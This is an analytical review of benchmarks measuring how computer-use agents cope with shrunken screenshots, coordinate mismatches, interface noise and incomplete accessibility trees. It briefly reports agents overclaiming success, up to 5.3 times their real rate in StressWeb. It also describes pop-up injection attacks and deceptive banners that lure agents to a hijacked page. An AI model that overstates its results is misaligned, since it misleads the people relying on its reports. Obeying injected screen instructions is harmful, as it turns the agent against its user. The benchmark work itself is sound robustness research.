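A tenth of 369 tasks is about 37, so each task is worth 2.7 percentage points. On the full set, GPT-4V solved 5.26% of the tasks with screenshots alone and 11.77% with set-of-marks, which would be about two and four tasks in the sample if it was typical. Four successes out of 37 are compatible with a true success rate between about 4% and 25%. Under McNemar's test, a difference is significant at the 5% level only if at least six tasks flip, all in the same direction. An agent that solves four tasks can't lose six, so the test could not have confirmed a decline even if the agent had failed every task at 0.2. To confirm an improvement at 0.4, the agent would have had to solve at least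 ten. The bump in the curve may therefore reflect luck on two or three tasks, especially as the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the output vary between runs. Xie and colleagues also write that higher resolution and a longer history can as much as double performance, but from a base of two tasks, that means solving only two more.

The rising curve for plain screenshots is easier to believe, because the single-click tests show the same pattern. But it has two possible causes. Smaller images have less detail, and the agent had to answer in the coordinates of the original 1920×1080 screen, which at a scale of 0.2 meant multiplying every position in the image by five. Xie and colleagues suspect that this coordinate mismatch, which set-of-marks avoids, explains the result.

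### Clicks in the wrong frame

The same discrepancy arises in a commercial agent if its software does not convert clicks after a resize. Anthropic's guidance for developers, from May 2026, gives the limits for the Claude 4.6 models as 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1.15 megapixels in total. Under these limits, a click on a button at x = 1800 on a 1920×1080 screen goes wrong in four steps:

1. The agent's software captures the screen and sends all 1920×1080 pixels, about 2.07 megapixels.
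2. The service shrinks the image to fit both limits. The edge limit alone would allow 1568 / 1920 = 82% of the original width, but the pixel limit allows only √(1.15 / 2.07) ≈ 74%. The smaller figure applies, so the model receives about 1430×804 pixels.
3. The model finds the button at x ≈ 1340 in this image and answers with that number.
4. The software moves the mouse to x = 1340 on the original screen, 460 pixels to the left of the button.

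The size of the miss depends on where the target is. If s is the ratio between the small image and the screen, then

> horizontal miss = (1 − s) · x
>
> vertical miss = (1 − s) · y

The click error is zero in the top left corner and grows towards the bottom right. With s = 0.745, a click stays within the width of a 100-pixel-wide button if the button's centre is within 196 pixels of the left edge, and within the height of a 30-pixel-high button if its centre is within 59 pixels of the top. An agent with this fault can open the first menu of a maximised window but miss almost everything else. A developer watching the run may think the agent is bad at finding things.

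The fix is to shrink the screenshot before sending it and multiply the returned coordinates by the inverse ratio. In the example, this moves the click back to x = 1340 × 1920 / 1430 ≈ 1800. Anthropic also warns that screenshots on Apple computers often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the screen has coordinates. These screenshots need their own conversion even if the service never shrinks them.

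A smaller error can remain after the resize. The current standard limits reduce a 1920×1080 screen to 1456×819, and Anthropic's current documentation says the service then pads the right and bottom edges of every image to a multiple of 28 pixels, which makes it 1456×840. The screenshot still fills only 819 of those rows. If the software divides by 840 instead of 819 when it converts the answer to screen coordinates, a click meant for a button at y = 1000 lands at y = 975, far enough off to miss a line in a menu.

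The standard tier of current models has nearly the same limits as the Claude 4.6 models. The high-resolution tier allows 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 patches, or about 3.75 megapixels, which matches Anthropic's May guidance for Claude Opus 4.7. Even on this tier, a 4K screenshot shrinks from 3840×2160 pixels to 2576×1449. If the click coordinates were not scaled back up, a click meant for a button at x = 3600 would land about 1,185 pixels too far left.

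Converting the coordinates doesn't restore lost detail. Coordinates in the wrong frame shift every click in the same direction, while lost detail makes clicks land in roughly the right area but miss small targets. Experiments on whole tasks usually report only whether the task succeeded, so their scores don't separate the two errors.

### AgentHijack: half-size screenshots and eight other disturbances

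*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports a much larger test than the one in OSWorld. It applies nine disturbances to all 369 OSWorld tasks, making 3,321 disturbed tasks, and evaluates nine agents that receive only screenshots. Some disturbances alter only the screenshot, by shrinking it or drawing red stars, a subtitle or a pop-up on it. Others change the machine, for instance by minimising every window at the third step. The table shows the results for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the strongest of the nine agents, and for the improved version that Sun and colleagues built from it.

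| Disturbance | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Improved version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.21% | 27.80% | 3.59 |
| Screenshot at half size | 11.69% | 12.53% | 0.84 |
| 50 red stars on the screenshot | 23.31% | 27.28% | 3.97 |
| Subtitle on the screenshot | 22.75% | 26.45% | 3.70 |
| Pop-up on the screenshot | 10.28% | 21.51% | 11.23 |
| Second application opened | 19.25% | 21.17% | 1.92 |
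| Stray click at step 3 | 22.54% | 24.37% | 1.83 |
| Windows minimised at step 3 | 20.84% | 24.51% | 3.67 |
| Outside network blocked | 22.02% | 23.09% | 1.07 |
| Screen locked at the start | 10.48% | 20.15% | 9.67 |

Halving the screenshot resolution lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate by 12.5 points, a loss of 52% of its successes. The stars lowered it by 0.9 points and the subtitle by 1.5, or three and five of the 369 tasks. Run-to-run variation could produce differences that small, so the stars and subtitle may have had no effect. The agent can apparently cope with clutter that leaves most of the interface sharp and in place, but not with a loss of detail in every element.

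The pop-up hurt performance even more than the small screenshot did. It contained an instruction to click a certain position to continue. Sun and colleagues took the method from earlier work on attacking agents with pop-ups. Because the pop-up exists only in the image, the agent can't close it, and a click on its button lands on whatever is underneath.

Sun and colleagues call the half-size condition a "resolution change" and say it imitates new hardware or changed display settings. The AgentHijack code only shrinks the captured image to 960×540, and the desktop behind it keeps its layout. On a real desktop, a lower display resolution would also rearrange the screen. Windows would shrink or overlap, toolbars would hide some buttons, and pages would need more scrolling. The condition therefore tests a corrupted observation in isolation, but not how agents cope with a rearranged screen.

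It is less clear whether the software converted the agents' clicks back to the full-size screen. Sun and colleagues report that clicks deviated from their targets in this condition, which fits either fault. Without conversion, every click would land at half its proper distance from the top left corner, and an agent could hit hardly anything. UI-TARS-1.5-7B still solved about 43 tasks. That is some evidence of conversion, though not proof, because an agent can solve some OSWorld tasks from the keyboard or a terminal. The set also contains 30 impossible tasks, such as using a feature that a program no longer has, which an agent passes by giving up.

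Lost detail alone could explain the drop. If an agent cannot recover from mistakes, a 7% relative drop in its success rate per step roughly halves its success rate on ten-step tasks, since 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48. The small Qwen3-VL models lost about that much per click on ordinary screens, though with images even smaller than the 960×540 used in the AgentHijack test. Anthropic's guidance for the Claude models advises against images below 960×540 because they lose too much detail.

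The other eight agents also scored lower on the small screenshots:

| Agent | Clean | Half size | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.38% | 14.32% | 36% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.20% | 10.03% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.99% | 6.38% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 6.98% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 5.38% | 4.82% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.24% | 3.68% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.23% | 2.54% | 40% |
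| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 3.97% | 1.64% | 59% |

The lower half of this table is not very informative. An agent that gave up immediately on every task would score 8.1%, because it would be right about the 30 impossible ones. Five of the nine agents did no better than that even on clean screenshots. GPT-4o's 10% loss is about two tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40% loss is about six. Only the losses of the three UI-TARS models and Qwen2.5-VL-72B are reasonably reliable, because they are based on 17 to 46 tasks each.

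All nine agents are also old and weak by the standards of 2026. The best systems on the OSWorld leaderboard had reached about 60% by November 2025, although they were allowed far more steps. Sun and colleagues allowed 10 steps (another passage of the paper gives 15), so an agent had few steps in which to recover from a missed click. A stronger agent with more steps might lose a smaller share of its successes, because it could try again or use a keyboard shortcut.

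### What the remedy repaired

The improved version differs from UI-TARS-1.5-7B in two ways, its training and the addition of a second model that watches the screen. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and its software strengthens whatever led to success. In the standard method, group relative policy optimisation, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the software scores each one against the others:

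> advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A successful attempt earns 1 and a badly formatted answer loses 1. Sun and colleagues used groups of four, so if one attempt succeeds and three fail, the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely.

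If all four attempts fail in the same way, the agent has no difference to learn from, which happens often when it fails three quarters of its tasks. The software therefore keeps earlier successes and swaps one into a group of failures. To improve robustness, Sun and colleagues run each of the four attempts with a different, randomly chosen visual disturbance instead of on identical clean screens. The agent can only do well across the group if its behaviour works under several disturbances. As a side effect, the scoring doesn't separate bad attempts from unlucky ones. An agent that is given the half-size screenshot and fails gets a negative score, even if it did everything right except for one unreadable icon.

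The second model, which Sun and colleagues call the onlooker, compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a short description of what changed. The agent reads these descriptions along with its past screenshots, so that it doesn't attribute a window that someone else minimised to its own action. Before the task starts, the onlooker also checks the screen for known faults and asks for help if it finds one. By default, the onlooker is another copy of the same fine-tuned model. Using a larger model, such as Qwen3-VL-235B, gave better results but cost more.

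The average score, including the clean condition, rose 4.15 points, from 18.74% to 22.89%. Over the nine disturbances alone, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scores 18.13% and the improved version 22.34%, a gain of 4.21 points. Including the clean condition also makes the original model's drop under corruption look smaller. Sun and colleagues report a drop of 5.47 points on the project page, but it is 6.08 points when the clean score is left out of the average.

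Most of the large gains came on the pop-up and the locked screen. The locked-screen result depends heavily on the onlooker's instructions, which list exactly two faults to look for, a login screen and a lost network connection, and both are in the benchmark. Scores also rose by 3.59 points on clean screens. Sun and colleagues drew their 128 training tasks from AgentHijack, so some of the improvement may come from practice on the same tasks rather than greater robustness.

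Under the half-size condition, the gain was only 0.84 points, or about three tasks. The improved version lost 55% of its clean successes there, slightly more than the original model's 52%. The visual disturbances used in training included shrinking, so the agent had presumably practised with small screenshots and still learned little from them. The onlooker doesn't help either, because it compares two images that have lost the same detail. It can report that a click had no effect, but the agent then has to choose another target from an equally small picture.

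A second, enlarged look, which helped in single-click tests, is a more promising fix. It should help even more when the agent can zoom in on the real screen, because the agent would then see detail missing from the small screenshot. AgentHijack did not include such an agent.

### Changing the display itself

*UI-CUBE* tests agents at different display resolutions, so the layout changes along with the image. Cristescu, Park and colleagues (2025) at UiPath, which sells office automation software, built 226 browser tasks. Of these, 136 are simple, such as picking a date or choosing from a drop-down list. The other 90 are long jobs in imitations of business software, such as copying customer records into a form. Five agents attempted the tasks on displays of 1024×768, 1920×1080 and 3840×2160 pixels (4K), and a program checked the final state of the application.

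Three of the agents are versions of UiPath's own ScreenAgent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 as the planning model. A separate set of vision models finds the element and returns its position. The scores below are for 1024×768, 1080p and 4K, in that order.

| Agent | Simple tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% → 73.5% → 37.5% | 11.9% → 11.9% → 4.5% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2% → 84.6% → 35.3% | 11.9% → 16.4% → 3.0% |
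| ScreenAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% → 82.4% → 39.0% | 10.5% → 13.4% → 11.9% |
| ScreenAgent with GPT-5 mini | 90.4% → 89.0% → 51.5% | 13.4% → 26.9% → 14.9% |
| ScreenAgent with GPT-5 | 94.1% → 91.2% → 69.1% | 17.9% → 28.4% → 11.9% |

On simple tasks, every agent did best on the smallest display. Most scored only slightly lower at 1080p, but at 4K scores were 25 to 56 points lower than at 1024×768. Cristescu and colleagues report variation of 10–20% in one passage and 40–55 points for Claude and OpenAI in another, and their table supports the larger figures. They attribute the decline to the larger number of possible screen positions and to models that don't generalise across screen scales.

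The image limits probably explain a good part of it. A 1024×768 screenshot fits within 1.15 megapixels, so a model with that limit receives it at full size. A 1080p screenshot shrinks to 74% of its width and a 4K one to 37%. If the browser draws its controls with the same number of pixels on each display, a calendar cell 24 pixels wide reaches the model as 24, 18 and 9 pixels. Claude's simple scores fall as those sizes do. The software must have converted the clicks back to screen coordinates, at least at 1080p, because otherwise they would have been up to 490 pixels off and the agent could hardly have solved 73.5% of the tasks.

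The loss at 4K also depended on the planner. The three ScreenAgent versions use the same vision models to find elements, yet from the smallest display to the largest they lost 54% of their simple successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43% with GPT-5 mini and 27% with GPT-5. A better planner may describe the target more precisely or detect sooner that a click failed. It may also have received a larger image than the others, because each company sets its own limits on image size. Whatever the reason, the smaller loss with the stronger planner supports the suspicion that AgentHijack's weak agents overstate the harm for current ones.

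On the long tasks, by contrast, four of the five agents scored highest at 1080p, and Claude did equally well at 1080p and 1024×768. Cristescu and colleagues note that a larger display shows more of a table or form at once, so the agent scrolls less and has less to remember. This would explain why GPT-5's score rose from 17.9% at 1024×768 to 28.4% at 1080p, before falling to 11.9% at 4K, where the controls became too small. These percentages are based on few tasks, though. Every long-task score is a whole number of 67ths, so the researchers seem to have scored 67 tasks instead of 90. GPT-5 solved 12, 19 and 8 of them at the three resolutions. The five agents together solved 44 at 1024×768, 65 at 1080p and 31 at 4K, so the peak is unlikely to be luck alone, but it is much less certain than the fall on simple tasks.

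### Choosing a size

More pixels help an agent only up to the resolution its model can use. *ScaleCUA* (2025), which describes a family of open computer-use models, reports a test of single clicks on screenshots of different sizes. Accuracy did not improve beyond 1080p and in some cases fell slightly.

Anthropic recommends starting at 1280×720 for the Claude 4.6 models and at 1080p for Opus 4.7, where its testers saw a meaningful improvement over 720p. It also found that Sonnet 4.6 handles heavily shrunken screenshots better than Opus 4.6, which is stronger at reasoning, and that Opus 4.7 largely closes the gap. Its guidance gives no success rates, so the size of these differences is unknown. Cutting the screenshot into tiles, drawing a coordinate grid over it and changing the algorithm that shrinks it are popular techniques, but they brought no consistent improvement in the same internal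 tests.

The most direct fix for a 4K display is to enlarge the controls before taking the screenshot. At 200% display scaling, a 16-pixel checkbox takes up 32 pixels of the screen and is still about 11 pixels wide after the screenshot shrinks to 1280×720, compared with about 5 without scaling. The agent then sees the same layout as on a 1080p display, so it loses the extra room of a 4K screen. Where scaling isn't possible, Anthropic suggests letting the model zoom in on part of the screen before it clicks, or using the keyboard for targets such as tiny checkboxes and system tray icons.

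## Visual noise compared with other interface disturbances

Small screenshots can hinder agents, and so can pages that load late, menus that open only when the pointer rests on them, and misleading labels. Wu and colleagues built RealGUINoise to compare classes of such disturbances. It has 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on Android phones. For the web tasks, they saved copies of pages from sites such as Google, Amazon and the BBC and added code to create the disturbances. For the phone tasks, they altered the source code of five open-source apps. Every task has a clean and a disturbed version, and an agent can interact with both.

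| Class | Main effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Changes how elements look or whether they are visible | Blurred page, tiny text, cookie banner |
| Temporal | Changes when information arrives | Slow loading, sudden redirect, incoming call |
| Behavioural | Changes how the interface responds | CAPTCHA, sideways scrolling, hover menus |
| Logical | Makes the content misleading or ambiguous | Wrong labels, text in dialect |

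The appendix lists 39 types of disturbance for the web and seven for phones, four more than the stated total of 42.

Five of the agents worked on the web tasks and two on the phone tasks. Six ran on GPT-5.5, so that differences between them would come mostly from the surrounding software. Claude Computer Use, which works only with Anthropic's models, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at a task in each condition, with at most ten steps per attempt.

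### How the runs were scored

Because Pass@3 needs only one success in three attempts, it shrinks the measured damage most for strong agents. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the chance p of solving a task in one attempt would follow from the Pass@3 score P:

> p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/3)

The formula converts Self-Operating Computer's scores of 85.6% and 71.4% into single-attempt scores of 48% and 34%, which raises its relative loss from 17% to 28%. For WebVoyager, a much weaker agent, the loss would rise only from 43% to 46%. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty. If the disturbances also made agents less consistent, the single-attempt loss could be larger.

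This kind of inconsistency is common. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports that the agent RoTS-32B succeeded on 47.4% of OSWorld tasks but scored only 33.8% on All-Pass@4, which, judging by its name, requires success in all four attempts.

GPT-5.5 judged the runs. Its instructions were to count a task as solved if the agent performed the correct action at any point, even if the agent became confused afterwards. It was also told which disturbance was present. GPT-5.5 also drove six of the seven agents, so as a judge it may misread the same things they do.

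In a pilot study, the judge agreed with human annotators 94.44% of the time on success and 97.22% on safety. Both rates, and the reported chance-corrected versions, are exactly what 36 runs would produce with two disagreements on success and one on safety. With a sample that small, the true agreement on success could be anywhere from about 81% to 99%. Only three or four of the 36 runs would have been unsafe, so the pilot gives little evidence of how well the judge spots unsafe behaviour.

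The third measure, the action difference rate, compares the steps of a disturbed run with those of a clean run. The judge treats each step as a unit made of the screen before, the action and the screen after. It then counts the substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the clean run:

> action difference rate = (S + D + I) / N

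If a clean run takes four steps, an agent that repeats those steps but also has to close two banners has a rate of 2/4 = 0.5. An agent that gives up before its first step has a rate of 4/4 = 1, and one that succeeds after five extra attempts at a click has a rate of 5/4 = 1.25. A high rate can therefore mean that the agent kept trying. Self-Operating Computer had the highest average rate of the seven agents (1.34) and also the highest success under noise. The phone agent AppAgent had the lowest average rate (0.79) and the lowest success (8.6%).

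### Visual noise did the least damage to success

| Class | Relative loss of success | Action difference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 35.3% | 1.06 |
| Logical | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Behavioural | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Visual | 16.0% | 1.15 |

At least five of the seven agents lost less under visual noise than they did overall, so its low ranking does not depend on one or two agents. WebVoyager, for instance, lost 20.0% under visual noise and 42.9% across all classes, and the phone agent Mobile-Agent-E lost 12.5% and 35.8%, respectively.

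The ranking of the other three classes is less certain because it rests on few tasks. Each type of disturbance has an average of between four and five web tasks and five phone tasks. The web agents may not have run all 172 of their tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 172 gives WebVoyager's scores of 31.3% and 17.9%, but 21 and 12 tasks out of 67 do.

The evidence for single disturbance types is weaker still because it rests on so few tasks. An incoming call and a notification banner each eliminated all the successes, but the two phone agents solved only 14 clean tasks each. Their reported losses under visual noise (five eighths and one eighth) imply that eight of each agent's 14 successes were in the visual class. That leaves at most 12 clean successes, across both agents, for calls, notifications and the one behavioural type on phones.

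Each task also seems to come with a single disturbance, so different classes of disturbance are tested on different tasks. Relative degradation adjusts for how many tasks an agent solved without disturbances, but not for how easily a disturbance makes those tasks fail. An agent has much more time to recover from a slow page in a two-step search than in an eight-step purchase.

The ten-step limit makes this worse for temporal noise, because waiting for a page or dismissing a call uses steps. Wu and colleagues take the limit to be fair because the human annotators finished every sampled task within it, but people waste fewer steps than models. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had computer science students and eight models do the same 149 tasks on ten purpose-built websites. On undisturbed pages, the students needed seven steps on average, and the models needed between 49 and 80.

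StressWeb is a useful cross-check because it avoids several of RealGUINoise's weaknesses. It runs the same tasks under every disturbance, allows 100 steps, and checks progress with scripts instead of a language model. The score is the share of intermediate checkpoints the agent passes, averaged here over the eight models.

| Condition | Checkpoints passed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54.3% | – |
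| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 49.8% | 8% |
| Failed clicks and typing (35% chance) | 46.1% | 15% |
| Resized, rotated and shifted elements | 45.8% | 16% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 21% |
| Double-click needed, with a notice | 31.3% | 42% |
| Double-click needed, without a notice | 26.2% | 52% |

Changes to a page's appearance again reduced performance by about 16%, and changes to its rules reduced it far more. When some buttons needed a double-click, most models kept trying single clicks or gave up. But when agents had 100 steps, unreliable clicks reduced performance no more than a distorted layout did. StressWeb has no slow pages or incoming calls, so it can't test the temporal class directly, but the result suggests that some of the 35.3% loss in RealGUINoise comes from its short step limit.

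Both rankings depend partly on how strong each disturbance is. Bai and colleagues set every disturbance to a moderate strength, and if clicks had failed 70% of the time, that condition would presumably have moved down the table. They also found that agents claimed many more successes than they achieved, up to 5.3 times as many under the changed click rules. This is another problem for best-of-three scores, because a user with three attempts has to know which one worked.

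### What counts as visual noise

In RealGUINoise, blurring a page, removing its colour or washing out the display barely reduced success, which agrees with the single-click tests, where filters did little harm. Wu and colleagues also class embedding one web page inside another as visual, but that reduced success to zero. Their visual class mixes changes that make content harder to see with banners, videos and invisible frames that cover it or intercept clicks. Many of these change the environment rather than corrupt the agent's observation of it. The 16.0% is an average over both kinds.

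The visual noise in RealGUINoise also excludes the most damaging visual fault found so far, a smaller screenshot, although two of the listed types shrink text. In the AgentHijack tests, Sun and colleagues found that UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded about half as often with half-size screenshots. The low rank of visual noise in RealGUINoise therefore doesn't show that resolution matters less than slow pages.

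Visual noise changed the agents' action sequences more than any other class of disturbance, although it reduced successes the least. Pop-ups probably account for much of the change, since an agent has to close a pop-up but can ignore a shadow. Among pairs of runs where the agent succeeded in both conditions, a pop-up with a tiny close button had an action difference rate of 1.60, the highest of any type, while heavy shadows behind the text had a rate of only 0.24.

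Across all successful pairs, the rate averaged 0.81. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a substantial change that success scores don't show, but they report no comparison between clean runs, so part of it must be ordinary variation between runs. The shadow result puts a rough upper limit on that variation, because if clean runs of those tasks differed from each other by much more than a quarter of their steps, the shadowed runs would have differed that much too. On that evidence, most of the 0.81 is a response to the disturbances, though a limit based on a handful of tasks may not hold for the rest.

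### Clicking coordinates or choosing from a list

Wu and colleagues also looked at whether an agent's design predicted how much its performance dropped under visual noise. Some agents look at the screen and give the coordinates of a click, while others choose from a list of elements that software has extracted from the page or app.

| Agent | How it selects a target | Visual-noise loss | Action difference rate, visual noise |
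|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Commands to a browser tool | 6.2% | 1.10 |
| Claude Computer Use | Coordinates | 6.6% | 0.67 |
| Self-Operating Computer | Coordinates | 10.1% | 1.33 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Coordinates | 12.5% | 1.69 |
| WebVoyager | Listed elements | 20.0% | 1.07 |
| Browser-Use | Listed elements | 41.4% | 1.06 |
| AppAgent | Listed elements | 62.5% | 0.70 |

The three coordinate agents lost less than the three list agents, even though a list of elements stays readable when the page is blurred and a screenshot doesn't. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the list can stop matching the screen. For example, a cookie banner may cover a button that is still on the list, so an agent that selects the button clicks the banner instead. An agent that works from the screenshot can see that the banner is in the way.

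Wu and colleagues call the pattern exploratory and warn against reading it as causal, because the agents also differ in their platforms, control loops and inputs, and Claude Computer Use has a different model. The pattern could also be due to chance. If the selection method made no difference, three given agents would still take the top three places among six one time in 20, and they examined several design features, which makes a chance pattern more likely. The 50-point gap between the two phone agents is a difference of only four tasks, since one lost five of its eight and the other lost one.

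OpenManus fits neither group because it received no screenshots in this experiment, only messages and the output of its tools. Blur and faded colours could not affect it, so its small loss doesn't measure how well it copes with degraded images. Browser-Use lost 41.4% even though it had the page's structure as well as a screenshot, so structured information did not guarantee robustness.

### Safety under noise

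Before the runs, the researchers listed unsafe actions and consequences for the tasks. The safety score is the share of runs in which the judge found none of these, so a run with one minor violation counts the same as a run with several serious ones.

The web agents' relative losses ranged from 3.2% to 20.3%. Claude Computer Use had the largest, falling from 98.6% to 78.6%. Both phone agents scored 100% on clean tasks, but Mobile-Agent-E dropped to 80.0% and AppAgent to 54.3%.

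Some of this decline comes from how the test works. Certain disturbances are traps that send the agent to a page reading "You are hijacked!", which stands in for real harm. The clean version has no such traps. In one recorded shopping task, the agent could see a deceptive banner clearly, but trusted it and clicked. It landed on the hijacked page, searched that page's source code for the product, and returned to the shop's search box only when it was running out of steps.

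The published safety scores combine all types of noise, so they don't show how much of Claude's 20-point drop came from visual noise. Two other results suggest that this was not the main cause. Claude lost only 6.6% of its successes under visual noise, and its actions changed far less (0.67) than under logical noise (1.79), the class that contains misleading labels. Neither figure measures safety, though, and the visual class includes an invisible frame that intercepts clicks. Wu and colleagues stored the full runs, so they could score safety for each class without rerunning the agents.

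## Accessibility trees with missing or truncated entries

Some agents, including three in RealGUINoise, choose their target from a list of elements and can act only on what the list contains. Browser and desktop agents usually get this list from the accessibility tree, which may leave elements unnamed, omit them, or include ones that nobody can reach.

### What an entry contains and how it breaks

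Each tree entry has a role, a name, a state and a number. In Vardanyan's browser agent, the entry for the "Total Weight (kg)" field has the number 39, the role "textbox", the field's label as its name, and the states "focused" and "required". To fill in the field, the model returns the number 39 and the text to type. The desktop trees in OSWorld also give each element's size and the position of its top left corner in pixels.

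Here is an invented booking form, first as it should be, then after the developer has left every control unnamed and the agent's software has cut the tree after five entries:

| No. | Intact tree | Damaged tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heading "Book a room" | heading "Book a room" |
| 2 | textbox "Arrival date", required | textbox, required |
| 3 | textbox "Discount code" | textbox |
| 4 | button "Apply code" | button |
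| 5 | checkbox "Late arrival", not ticked | checkbox, not ticked |
| 6 | button "Reserve" | (absent) |

Suppose the task is to enter a discount code and reserve the room. With the damaged tree, the agent can still type the code into entry 3, but it has to guess that this is the right field. It can't click "Reserve" because it has no number to return. It may well click entry 4, the only button left, and assume it has made the booking.

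Many of these faults begin with the developer. Vardanyan found that even well-known form builders have unlabelled buttons for opening date pickers and dropdown menus. If a developer builds a dropdown from generic blocks of markup, the tree may contain the words but no role to show that they form a menu. Kwon and Lee (2026), whose *Region4Web* method groups a page's elements by purpose, say the tree gives weak cues for such markup and for canvas drawings. Some sites also put tooltips and help text at the end of the page's code, with nothing in the tree to connect them to the field they explain.

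A page's accessibility tree never includes alerts, the small message boxes that scripts can open in the browser. In *WebOperator*, a paper on a browser agent that explores several possible actions, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) point out that an alert may contain an error message or a request for confirmation. If a shop's site shows an "out of stock" alert after an order, the agent may see an unchanged form and submit it again.

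Accessibility trees can also contain too many entries. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trees in OSWorld include elements that are not visible on screen and list some visible elements several times under different roles. The trees also place an open dialog on the same level as the controls behind it.

Some applications provide no usable accessibility tree. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 long tasks on desktops, phones and the web, used only screenshots in its reported experiments, partly because trees can be incomplete or unavailable. Its software also supports tree-only input, but the published scores for models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 don't measure how well these models perform with a damaged tree.

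### How many controls have no name

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured missing names in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. Rico dates from 2017 and AndroidControl from 2024. Android developers can give an element a content description, a short text that a screen reader speaks when the element shows no text of its own. The researchers wrote a program that checked 17.4 million elements, discarded the invisible ones, and applied this rule to the rest:

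> needs a description = shows no text, and is an image or something the user can tap or fill in
>
> coverage = elements that need a description and have one / elements that need one

Containers and embedded web pages are exempt. The table gives the coverage for the main types of element.

| Element type | Rico | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| All that need a description | 17.7% | 57.3% |
| Buttons | 45.3% | 72.3% |
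| Images | 9.6% | 58.4% |
| Input controls | 2.2% | 27.2% |

In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that need a description have none. For input controls such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, the figure is 73%. To check the rule, both researchers classified a sample of 300 elements by hand. Their chance-corrected agreement on label status was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, and the program's agreement with each of them was about 0.95.

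The method overstates the gap an agent faces in several ways. The program can't tell a decorative image from a meaningful one, so it counts some elements that need no description, which makes 43% an upper bound. It also ignores other sources of a name that a screen reader can use, such as a linked label, the text inside an element, or the grey hint in many text fields ("Enter your email"). Counting hints as names lowers the gap for input controls from 73% to 69%. A model that reads the whole tree can also use nearby entries, and can often infer what an unnamed switch does from the words "Wi-Fi" in the entry before it.

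The rule can also miss gaps because it exempts any element that shows text. For example, a field already containing "Berlin" passes even if nothing indicates whether Berlin is the departure or the destination.

Both collections cover only Android, so the percentages don't carry over to websites or desktop programs. The large difference between them also doesn't show that apps improved over seven years, because Rico came from a broad crawl of free apps, while AndroidControl used apps chosen to suit task demonstrations, which are probably better maintained.

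The study measures missing labels but does not test agents on tasks. The nearest result comes from the human demonstrations in AndroidControl. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether these took more steps when the first screen in the app was poorly described, and found no association (a ratio of 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.895 to 1.086). But the demonstrators could see the screen and did not need the descriptions, so the result may not hold for an agent that reads only the tree.

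Among tappable graphics without text, 70% of those that the demonstrators touched had a description, compared with 61% of the others on the same screens. If a task needs taps on three such icons and gaps occur independently, all three have descriptions in 0.70³ = 34% of tasks. The true share is probably higher because gaps cluster in badly labelled apps. An agent can also sometimes guess an icon's function from its neighbours, so missing labels could cause few or many tasks to fail.

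The difference between 70% and 61% also suggests that benchmarks built from such demonstrations may be too easy in this respect, because their targets are better labelled than the rest of the screen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that benchmark designers report success separately for targets with and without a description. Running the same tasks with a complete tree and with a copy that lacks the names would give stronger evidence.

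### What a length limit cuts off

Even a complete tree may not reach the model in full. In Kwon and Lee's tests on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, the tree averaged about 6,400 tokens per step. Vardanyan gives 10,000 tokens as an example size for one snapshot and caps his snapshots at 50,000 characters. Software that simply truncates the tree writes out the elements in the order they appear in the page's code and stops at the limit.

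The effect of truncation depends on the page's layout. If the tree is cut off at 50,000 characters and an entry averages 80 characters, the agent receives the first 625 entries. Suppose a shop page has 40 entries of menus, then 100 products with eight entries each, then a "Next page" button. The agent receives the menus and the first 73 products. If its task is to find the cheapest item, it compares 73 prices instead of 100 and has no button for reaching the next page. On a news article with a long footer of legal links, the same limit might remove nothing useful.

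An element's position in the code can also differ from its position on the screen. Developers often attach tooltips and dialogs to the end of the page's code so that the browser draws them on top of everything else. Truncation then removes the dialog blocking the page and keeps the controls behind it.

A warning at the point where an accessibility tree is cut off shows that entries are missing. *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that judge whether another agent has completed its task, instructs judges that a truncated tree contains only the first portion and that they should query the environment rather than assume anything about the rest. Without this warning, a judge looking for a new order at the bottom of a long table could wrongly conclude that the other agent had failed.

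Dihan and colleagues truncate the tree by screen position instead. If the tree fits in the model's context, the agent receives the whole page and can't scroll. If it doesn't fit, the agent receives only the elements in view and can scroll up or down to reach the rest.

A brief search found no experiment that varies the size limit on an accessibility tree and reports agents' success at each setting. The available studies instead compare methods of shortening the tree, though some of their results bear on how much a given limit reduces success.

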